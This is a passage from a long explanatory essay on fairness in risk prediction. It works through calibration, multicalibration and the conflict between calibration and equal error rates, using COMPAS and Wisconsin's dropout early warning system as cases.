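The philosopher Benjamin Eva had already used overlapping groups to argue that fairness does not require calibration. In his example, which Hu discusses, an insurer scores drivers by their credit history. One score overstates the risk of older drivers compared with younger ones, and another understates it by as much, so neither age group does better overall. Hu replies that this does little for the older driver with good credit who pays too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva proposes that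 average scores should mirror base rates. Any calibrated score meets this condition. In the student example, the average scores are 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, the same as the base rates.

### Calibrated scores that distinguish no one

Suppose the district replaced its model with a score of 0.4 for every student in A and 0.2 for every student in B. These scores would be perfectly calibrated within both groups but useless for finding the students in either group who need help. With a threshold of 0.3, the district would flag all of A and none of B. It would catch every dropout in A, but it would also flag 600 students who would have stayed and miss all 200 dropouts in B.

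*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that studies most of its applicants closely but gives everyone in a poorer community the same low chance of repaying. If that number matches the community's average repayment rate, the scores are calibrated, but the members who would have repaid still don't get loans.

Sometimes a group average is the best available prediction. Hedden considers unlabelled coins in two rooms, where we know only that every coin in one room has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 and 0.3, so the prediction depends on the room alone. Hedden would accept this and give up the idea that an algorithm must ignore group membership. The lender can't justify using group averages this way, because it could have used its records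 to distinguish between applicants. Checking calibration within two large groups can't distinguish the lender's case from that of the coins.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration in many overlapping groups at once, a condition they named multicalibration. The groups are all those that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as every combination of up to four recorded attributes. They need not involve race or sex. The procedure works on any existing score:

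1. Choose a collection of groups and a tolerance α, such as 0.05.
2. For each group and each score, compare the score with the share of those people who have the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than α, move the score of those people to the actual share. Skip sets of people too small to measure reliably.
4. Repeat until no such gap is left.

Suppose the original model in the student example gave 0.6 to exactly the students with many absences. The district starts from the useless scores of 0.4 and 0.2 and checks two groups, students with many absences and those with few.

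| Students corrected | Old score | Share who drop out | New score | Fall in total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with many absences | 0.4 | 60% | 0.6 | 600 × 0.2² = 24 |
| 400 with few absences | 0.4 | 10% | 0.1 | 400 × 0.3² = 36 |
| 200 with many absences | 0.2 | 60% | 0.6 | 200 × 0.4² = 32 |
| 800 with few absences | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 | 800 × 0.1² = 8 |

Four corrections recover the original model. After the first, the scores are miscalibrated for group A as a whole, because the 400 students still scored 0.4 have only a 10% chance of dropping out. Corrections can undo one another in this way, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops.

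It does stop, because every correction lowers the squared error, the sum of (score − outcome)² over everyone, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Take n people who share a score v, of whom a share μ have the outcome. Their squared error is

n(v − μ)² + nμ(1 − μ)

Changing the score from v to μ removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If v and μ differ by more than α and the people whose scores change make up at least a share q of the population, each correction lowers the average squared error by more than qα². That error always lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(qα²) corrections. For α = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the limit is 2,000. In the student example, the average squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

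The same reasoning shows why this constraint need not reduce accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, a correction either leaves the predictions for those n people unchanged or switches them to the outcome most of them had. Accuracy therefore stays the same or rises, here from 70% (nobody flagged) to 78%. This holds for the data used in the corrections. For the true risks, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any class of models, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in the class. That bound is loose, since at α = 0.01 it allows an increase of 0.06, more than the difference between the useless scores and the good ones in the student example. Their proof is more reassuring than the bound because it shows that any large change the procedure makes to a model's predictions is an improvement.

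Searching for miscalibrated groups can be slow because the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. For some rich collections, no method can do much better under standard cryptographic assumptions. Multicalibration also can't help when the records contain too little about a community to identify its creditworthy members, or when past discrimination lowered their incomes. Hu adds that people will still belong to groups outside the collection, so the same score may still mean different things for different people.

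### When the corrections help, and how much data they need

A flexible model trained to minimize squared error should already have shifted a subgroup's scores if doing so would lower that error. Ordinary training might therefore be enough to produce multicalibrated scores. Hansen and colleagues tested this with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, five containing tables of records such as incomes and loans and four containing text or images. They compared models by the calibration error of the worst-off group.

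On the tables, the corrections did not improve on ordinary training for simple neural networks. They did help models that were initially poorly calibrated, and large image and language models. The results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and a bad choice made it fit noise in the data. Older methods that adjust all scores with a single curve, ignoring groups, sometimes did nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. Records set aside for the corrections also can't be used for training. School records are tables, so a district would do well to measure calibration in the groups it cares about before correcting anything.

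*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data any method needs to keep the calibration error in every group below ε. The error is the average gap between score and outcome rate, weighted by the number of people at each score. When the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the data needed is proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data. Calibration for the population as a whole needs only 1/ε², or about four times as much data for half the error, because giving everyone the average outcome rate is enough. The guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm, converted to the same measure, grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the error would take about 128 times as much.

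The algorithms that reach 1/ε³ assign scores partly at random, so two students with identical records could get different scores, which a school might find hard to defend. A simpler method for a fixed list of groups needs only 1/ε². It divides people into cells by which groups they belong to and gives each cell its own average. But k overlapping groups can produce 2^k cells, and the data needed grows with the number of cells. Three groups would split the 2,000 students into at most eight cells, while ten could split them into 1,024, or about two students per cell.

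## Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and checked court records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and gives counts from which these figures follow:

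| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, of whom reoffended | 2,174, 1,369 | 854, 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates were unequal. Northpointe replied that precision was similar for both groups, so a flag meant much the same thing for each. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found roughly equal precision, approximate calibration by race and very unequal error rates in the same data.

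If a flag added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Criminal history explains only part of this gap. In this group, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

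Northpointe's defence also held only for race. Among defendants with scores of 8 to 10, 61% of men reoffended but only 47.5% of women, and Broward County did not use the separate test that Northpointe offers for women. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that reoffenders made up 45.1% of ProPublica's dataset, when the correct share was 36.2%. Correcting this lowers precision but hardly changes the error rates, because each error rate is calculated either only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

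### An equation linking the rates

Chouldechova explained the dispute with an equation that holds for any classifier. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. The classifier flags TPR × pN people who have the outcome and FPR × (1 − p)N who do not. Precision fixes the ratio of false to true positives:

FPR × (1 − p)N / (TPR × pN) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

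Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the student example, this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 40% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10% for group B, as before.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. Those odds are 0.67 in A and 0.25 in B, so with equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be 2.7 times as high in A as in B. It is four times as high because the true positive rate is also 1.5 times as high in A. For COMPAS, the difference in odds contributes a factor of 1.6 and the difference in true positive rates a factor of 1.4. Slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio of false positive rates from 2.2 to 1.9.

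A designer therefore has to give up one of the three equalities. The district could do so in any of these ways:

| What the district equalizes | Flagged in A, B | True positive rate in A, B | False positive rate in A, B | Precision in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only (the original classifier) | 600, 200 | 90%, 60% | 40%, 10% | 60%, 60% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 150, 200 | 22.5%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 60%, 60% |
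| Precision and true positive rate | 400, 200 | 60%, 60% | 27%, 10% | 60%, 60% |
| Both error rates | 450, 375 | 67.5%, 67.5% | 30%, 30% | 60%, 36% |

In the second and third rows, the district flags a random selection of the high scorers in A. In the last row, it flags 450 of the 600 high scorers in A. In B, it flags 195 of the 200 high scorers and 180 students who scored 0.1.

The second option would be just as drastic for COMPAS. Chouldechova calculates that the tool would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% now. She suggests that it may sometimes be best to give up equal precision, for example by using a different threshold for each group. The other two options can narrow the gap among people with one outcome while widening it among people with the other.

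The equation allows one exception. If precision is 100%, there are no false positives in either group, whatever the base rates. A district that somehow flagged exactly half of the future dropouts in each group, and nobody else, would have equal precision and equal error rates. But 25% of the unflagged students in A would drop out, compared with 11% in B, so being unflagged would imply a different risk in each group. A condition that covers every student's score rules out this exception.

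### The theorem for scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan replaced error rates with average scores and considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in every group.

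"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't have it. The paper proves that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition.

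*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan et al., 2017) gives a short geometric proof of the conflict. For one group, let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and let z be the average of (1 − score) among people with the outcome. These extend the false positive and false negative rates, respectively, from flags to scores.

1. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to pN, the number of people with the outcome.
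2. People without the outcome contribute (1 − p)N × x to that total, and people with it contribute pN × (1 − z).
3. So (1 − p)x + p(1 − z) = p, which simplifies to z = x × (1 − p)/p.
4. On a graph of z against x, every calibrated score for the group therefore lies on a line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p.
5. Conditions 2 and 3 require both groups to be at the same point. If their base rates differ, their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin, where x and z are both 0 and prediction is perfect.

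In the student example, group A is at x = 0.30 and z = 0.45, on a line with slope 1.5. Group B is at x = 0.15 and z = 0.60, on a line with slope 4.

When base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions. Other calibrated scores may still not satisfy all three. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms had a base rate of 50%, but the rooms were at different points on the same line because the labels in one were more informative.

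### Equalizing only one kind of error

Pleiss and colleagues also asked whether a calibrated score can equalize just one of the two error measures. Lowering a group's error rates takes better predictions. If the current ones are already the best available, the only way to close the gap is to raise the error rates of the group with fewer errors. Their method replaces the scores of a random share of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and no other calibrated method produces fewer errors.

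A group's line ends where everyone in the group gets its base rate as their score. In the student example, the district would have to raise B's average score among students who stay from 0.15 to 0.30 to match A's. A calibrated score can raise it only to 0.20, B's base rate. It is barely possible to equalize the average score of dropouts, but the district would have to give all 1,000 students in A a score of 0.4. Among students who stay, the gap between the groups' average scores would then grow from 0.15 to 0.25.

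Pleiss and colleagues found a similar range of results in real data. In income predictions, equalizing false negatives between women and men widened the gap in false positives. For heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older adults and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. This weighted error was already nearly the same for both groups, so equalizing it took little change. For COMPAS, equalizing false positives was impossible for the same reason as in B. They also proved that equalizing a second, different combination of false positives and false negatives as well requires perfect prediction.

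### How much has to be unequal

The theorem leaves open how large the inequalities must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate this for any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a share s of all the people with score s have the outcome, even if the share differs between groups. Two kinds of gap count. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. With suitable weights,

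miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [Pr(G = A | Y = 1) − Pr(G = A | Y = 0)]

Each gap's weight is the share of all people who have that score or outcome, multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the share of those people in group A. A gap therefore counts for little when few people have that score or outcome, or when nearly all of them belong to one group.

In the student example, the mean squared error is 0.15. Group A supplies 400 of the 600 dropouts and 600 of the 1,400 students who stay, a difference of 0.667 − 0.429 = 0.238. The right side is therefore 0.15 × 0.238 = 0.0357. On the left side, miscalibration is zero. Dropouts have an average score of 0.55 in A and 0.40 in B, and students who stay average 0.30 and 0.15. Both gaps are 0.15, but they have different weights:

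- Dropouts: 0.15 × 0.3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.0100
- Students who stay: 0.15 × 0.7 × 3/7 × 4/7 = 0.0257

The proof splits up a covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Here the covariance between belonging to A and dropping out is 0.05. The part that remains among students with the same score is miscalibration, which is zero here. Because the score is calibrated overall, the rest, 0.05, equals the covariance between group and score. Part of this arises only because dropouts have higher scores and A has more dropouts. Dropouts average 0.50 and students who stay average 0.21, a difference of 0.286 before rounding, so this part is 0.286 × 0.05 = 0.0143. The remaining 0.0357 is imbalance, a link between group and score among students with the same outcome. A more accurate score separates dropouts from other students better, which reduces the imbalance.

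Three scores for the same 2,000 students show how the total moves:

| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.1, from the original model | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0357 | 0.0357 |
| 0.4 for all of A, 0.2 for all of B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0476 | 0.0476 |
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.21 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true of the total gap between groups, in which a gap against one group offsets a gap against the other. A small total can therefore contain two large gaps in opposite directions, and improving accuracy can widen a particular gap.

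Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS data and three other datasets, using four types of model and a growing number of input variables. The measured totals closely followed the prediction, as expected for an algebraic identity. Their second experiment, which is more informative, tested standard methods for reducing unfairness. These methods tended to shrink one kind of gap while enlarging the other, and because they also tended to reduce accuracy, the total grew. When a model was penalized for imbalance, heavier penalties reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. On COMPAS, penalizing imbalance only among reoffenders reversed the direction of the imbalance among everyone else. In some of the other datasets, both imbalances shrank.

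### Allowing small gaps

Few institutions need rates to be exactly equal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. It finds that many combinations of error rates and precision satisfy all three conditions within such a margin, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets support this.

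This is compatible with the approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved, in which a score that nearly meets their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. "Nearly" can include sizable differences, and Chouldechova's equation can be used to calculate their effect. Suppose the district accepts a gap of five points in each error rate, and precision is 65% in A and 60% in B. With base rates of 40% and 20%, a classifier can then catch at most 30% of the dropouts in A and 35% in B. With base rates of 30% and 20%, the limits rise to 91% and 96%. A ten-point difference in base rates is therefore a much smaller obstacle than a twenty-point one. These limits come from arithmetic alone, and the data may not allow a classifier that reaches them. With the two scores it has, the district could catch at most 25% of the dropouts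 in A and 30% in B.

Bell and colleagues also find that the conditions are easier to meet when there are fewer places to give out. One reason is that flagging very few people keeps every group's false positive rate close to zero, so the gap between groups is small in percentage points. But with equal precision and equal true positive rates, students in A who stay would still be 2.7 times as likely as those in B to get a needless flag, however few students the district flagged.

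### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration of the score, but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions that result from applying one threshold to everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) prove in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that this is possible whenever some classifier has equal error rates and meets a further requirement within each group. The share of people with the outcome must be at least as high as the threshold among those the classifier flags, and below the threshold among those it does not.

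The last classifier in the table of options passes this check for a threshold of 0.3. Of the students it flags, 60% drop out in A and 36% in B. Of those it does not flag, 24% drop out in A and 10% in B. If the district scores each student with the dropout rate for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated within both groups, and a single threshold of 0.3 produces equal error rates.

With a threshold of 0.5, the only way to equalize the error rates would be to flag nobody. At least half of the flagged students in B would have to be future dropouts, so B's true positive rate would have to be at least four times its false positive rate. In A, the true positive rate can be at most 2.25 times the false positive rate.

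The new scores are calibrated but less informative. In group A, 150 students whose records indicate a 60% risk now have a score of 0.24, while in group B, 180 students whose records indicate a 10% risk have a score of 0.36. Accuracy falls from 78% to 69%. A counsellor who saw the original scores would have good reason to ignore the new ones. Reich and Vijaykumar reduce these losses by searching for the most accurate scores that meet both conditions, but their method still changes some scores at random. They also acknowledge that precision remains unequal.

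On COMPAS data, with a threshold of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar's method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. This is compatible with the negative result of Pleiss and colleagues, who required equal averages of the scores themselves, not equal error rates at a threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. With the most accurate score, the lender would have approved 79.5% of reliable payers with more education and 66.1% of those with less. With their calibrated score, it would have approved 72.7% of both groups, and its loss, a weighted count of its errors, would have risen from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive information out of the data worked much worse, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

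### Outcomes other than yes or no

The theorem also depends on the outcome having only two values. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample, restated here with exam marks. Suppose marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model can tell only whether a student will finish in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 75 or 25. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, marks don't depend on group.

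The average mark is then 70 in A and 30 in B, and the predictions are far from perfect. But students with a prediction of 75 average 75 in both groups, and those with a prediction of 25 average 25, so the predictions are calibrated. They are also balanced, because any two students with the same mark get the same prediction.

This works because the model never puts a student in the wrong half. If the school converted the marks to pass or fail with a pass mark of 60, the original theorem would apply and the conflict would return. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict extends to numerical outcomes if two assumptions hold. First, the share of students who belong to A either only rises or only falls as marks increase. Second, the average prediction changes no faster than the mark itself. The counterexample breaks the second assumption because the prediction jumps by 50 points between marks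 of 49 and 51. Whether a real model breaks it depends on how its designers fit it.

### Deciding which condition to give up

The theorem supports neither side of the COMPAS dispute. Someone who thinks fairness requires calibration can conclude that unequal error rates are unavoidable, and someone who thinks it requires equal error rates can conclude that miscalibration is unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Choosing between the two conditions depends on the moral arguments for each and on how being flagged affects people.

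*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can satisfy every criterion and still differ in ways the list doesn't measure.

A vendor cannot use the theorem to justify a gap in error rates of any particular size. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, some gap is unavoidable, but better information about defendants could make it smaller. Pleiss and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more data or more useful variables for the group with the worse predictions.

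The base rates may also be wrong, because COMPAS data record arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, policing causes some of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates, and therefore some of the conflict between the two conditions.

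## Wisconsin's dropout warnings under both conditions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicted which students would fail to graduate from high school on time. The state began piloting it in 2012 and withdrew it in 2023. A state analysis in 2021 found much higher false alarm rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. University researchers later found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students, but that the errors gave White students priority over them for help.

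### How the system labelled students

Wisconsin has some of the widest racial gaps in US education. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) gives on-time graduation rates of 94% for White, 82% for Hispanic and 71% for Black students. In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor cut school funding instead, and the department turned to predicting which students were likely to drop out.

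DEWS gave students in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating within four years of entering high school, so a low score meant a high risk. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, family income, disability, gender and race, as well as averages for the student's school. The department retrained the models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so it trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

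According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was labeled high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so a high-risk label generally meant a score below about 75.5. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first but did not require them to.

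Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth graders through to graduation. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 students:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
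| All | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

If only the high-risk label counts as a flag, precision is 30%, the true positive rate is about 49% and the false positive rate is 8%. The label therefore missed about half of future dropouts, although the reporter who investigated DEWS for The Markup said in a PBS Wisconsin interview, *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), that the department had accepted many false alarms in order to catch all of them.

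### Which false alarms the state counted

Feathers published the results of the state's 2021 analysis in an article called *False Alarm*. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

"False alarm rate" can mean the share of high-risk labels that turn out wrong, or the false positive rate, which here is the share of on-time graduates who were labeled high-risk. The Markup seems to mean the first, since it reports in its summary that DEWS is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a student won't graduate, and wrong at significantly greater rates for Black and Hispanic students.

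That reading is very hard to reconcile with the data from Perdomo and colleagues. About 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time, and the share was larger at higher scores. Unless most of the White students labelled high risk scored well below 35, around 80% or more of their labels were wrong. Another group's share of wrong labels could not then be 42 points higher, because it would exceed 100%.

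A gap of 42 percentage points in the false positive rate is quite possible. Suppose the rate was 3% for White students and 45% for Black students. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023) reports that Black students make up 9% of the state's public school students. About 75% of them graduate on time, so Black students would account for about 30 of the 77 false alarms in the table. The state therefore almost certainly compared false positive rates. A Black student who was going to graduate was far more likely than a White one to be labeled high-risk, but the label was probably wrong less often for Black students.

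### Closer to the truth, but in the wrong order

The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students who had graduated on time 60% of the time. This calibration claim was wrong. Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students' scores averaged around 35, about 45 points too low, and non-White students' scores averaged closer to 60, about 20 points too low.

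The scores understated White students' chances of graduating more than non-White students'. An equal error for everyone would do little harm if schools used the scores only to rank students. But with these scores, a school that started with the lowest would reach a White student at 35 before a non-White student at 60, although both had the same chance of graduating. The same pattern held at every level of risk. The school would also reach students with disabilities and students from low-income families later than others at equal risk.

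Both of these students would have been labelled high-risk, so a school could have treated them alike unless it had too little help for everyone with that label, in which case their order would matter. The error also affects who gets the label, because a White student just below the cut-off had a better chance of graduating than a non-White student with the same score. Perdomo and colleagues do not know whether any of this widened the gaps in graduation. Their non-White group also includes Asian and multiracial students, so it is not directly comparable with the state's figures for Black and Hispanic students.

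The miscalibration was avoidable. Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on the same student records plus census and school-finance data, and the resulting scores were well calibrated for students overall, non-White students and students from low-income families.

### What equal false alarm rates would do

The two-group student example can reproduce both findings. Suppose the model gave the 200 high-risk students in B a risk score of 0.8 instead of 0.6 and left the other scores unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the district would still flag 600 students in A and 200 in B, and the false positive rates would still be 40% and 10%. But if the district had only 200 tutoring places and filled them from the highest score down, every place would go to a student in B. The 600 flagged students in A would get no tutoring, even though they have the same 60% risk of dropping out as the students in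 B who would.

The district could fill the 200 places in other ways. The rates below count a student as flagged only if the student gets a place:

| How the district fills 200 places | Places in A, B | False positive rate in A, B | True positive rate in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first, with B's risk overstated | 0, 200 | 0%, 10% | 0%, 60% |
| Corrected scores, with a lottery among equal scores | 150, 50 | 10%, 2.5% | 22.5%, 15% |
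| Equal false positive rates | 86, 114 | 6%, 6% | 13%, 34% |

Correcting the scores gives group A three quarters of the places, which matches its share of the high-risk students. Equalizing the false positive rates would take 64 of those places away from A. Group B has more students who will stay in school, so it can receive more unneeded places before its false positive rate reaches A's.

Wisconsin's base rates differ in the same direction. If the state had corrected the scores and kept the number of high-risk labels fixed, labels would have moved from White to non-White students, and the gap in false positive rates would have grown. To close that gap with the same predictions, the state would have had to remove labels from Black students or add them to White students who were likely to graduate. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems in colleges, similarly notes that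 when an adviser has a month to see forty flagged students, each fairness adjustment moves some students onto the list and others off it.

Whether students are worse off without a label depends on what the label brings. A department spokesperson told PBS Wisconsin that the label was meant to give students access to help. But The Markup found that middle schools in the city of Racine used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. One superintendent said of the department, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatizing, and Townsend, a Black student at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote that the state should use the predictions to improve schools in higher-risk areas instead of labelling children.

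### Whether the label helped

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect on graduation by comparing students on either side of the cut-off. Students whose score plus margin was just below 78.5 got a high-risk label, and those just above it got a moderate one. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would be an effect of the label. The comparison covered 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, all in districts that logged on to the system.

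The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The Markup reported this as no effect. That is too strong, because the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The estimate depends on which students the comparison includes. It falls to 2.4 points with a window twice as wide, and for non-White students alone it is 1.8 points, with an interval from −7 to 10.7.

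There is some reason to doubt the higher figures. Five points would be a large gain from a label, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. Two large randomized trials of other early warning systems, cited by Perdomo and colleagues, found little effect after one or two years. But the Wisconsin estimate applies only to students near the cut-off. Students with much lower scores, whom schools were supposed to help first, may have gained more or less.

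The estimate does help determine how many of the false alarms were students whom the label helped to graduate. Of every 100 students labelled high risk, about 70 graduated. If the label raised the chance of graduating by five points for all of them, 65 would have graduated without it, and even at the top of the interval the number would be 58. Most of the false alarms were therefore students who did not need the warning to graduate.

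Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a version of the true positive rate that measures benefit directly. It takes the people who would have a good outcome with help but not without it, and compares the share of them in each group who get help:

Pr(helped | Y(1) > Y(0), G = A) − Pr(helped | Y(1) > Y(0), G = B)

Here Y(1) is 1 if the student would graduate with help and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way, but without help. By this measure, a district gets no credit for tutoring students who would drop out regardless. No one can observe both outcomes for the same student, so estimating the gap requires further assumptions, for example that help never makes anyone worse off.

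### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per student and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% whom each model rated least likely to graduate. In these two groups, 61% of the students picked by the full model graduated on time, as did 68% of those picked by the school-and-district model.

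They conclude that the simpler model would target help just as well. They assume that help adds the same number of percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Tutoring that adds five points then produces five more graduates per 100 students, whether those students started at 61% or 68%.

The comparison depends mostly on this assumption. If help works mainly for students who would otherwise drop out, the full model is better, because 39 of every 100 students it selects would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32 for the simpler model. But the students the simpler model selected had better attendance and test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and easier to help.

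The simpler model works as well as it does because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated. Five high schools, where more than two thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Since the model gives the same score to everyone in the same school environment, it can't rank one student ahead of a classmate because of race. It also misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

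Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Segregation alone may not be enough for the result to hold. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) modelled how risk is spread across neighbourhoods and found that individual targeting still had significant value even in a highly segregated city.

### What the state did

The doubtful benefit also created a legal problem. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that, under civil rights standards, a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but a system that doesn't prevent them is hard to defend on that ground. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data wherever that would serve the purpose.

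On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed DEWS from school dashboards, along with a related system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In a letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore data tools that meet current needs, and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. The letter did not mention race or error rates. The department still says on its web page that it is evaluating the future of both systems.

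The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. These graduates entered ninth grade in 2021, while DEWS was still running, so the rate is not evidence that the state does better without it.

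## Training a model under a fairness constraint

A district that has chosen a condition, such as equal opportunity, can write it into the fitting of the model. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (the numbers inside a model, such as the weight it gives to absences) with the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Constrained training considers only parameters that keep the gap between groups within the slack ε. With TPR for the true positive rate, the problem is

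minimize the average loss over all students
subject to −ε ≤ TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≤ ε

Equalized odds adds the same limit for false positive rates.

### Why error rates are hard to constrain

Most training algorithms calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Error rates don't provide such a direction, because they change only when a score crosses the threshold. If a step raises the score of a dropout in group B from 0.42 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the group's true positive rate does not change. Once the score passes 0.5, the rate jumps by half a percentage point, because the group has 200 dropouts.

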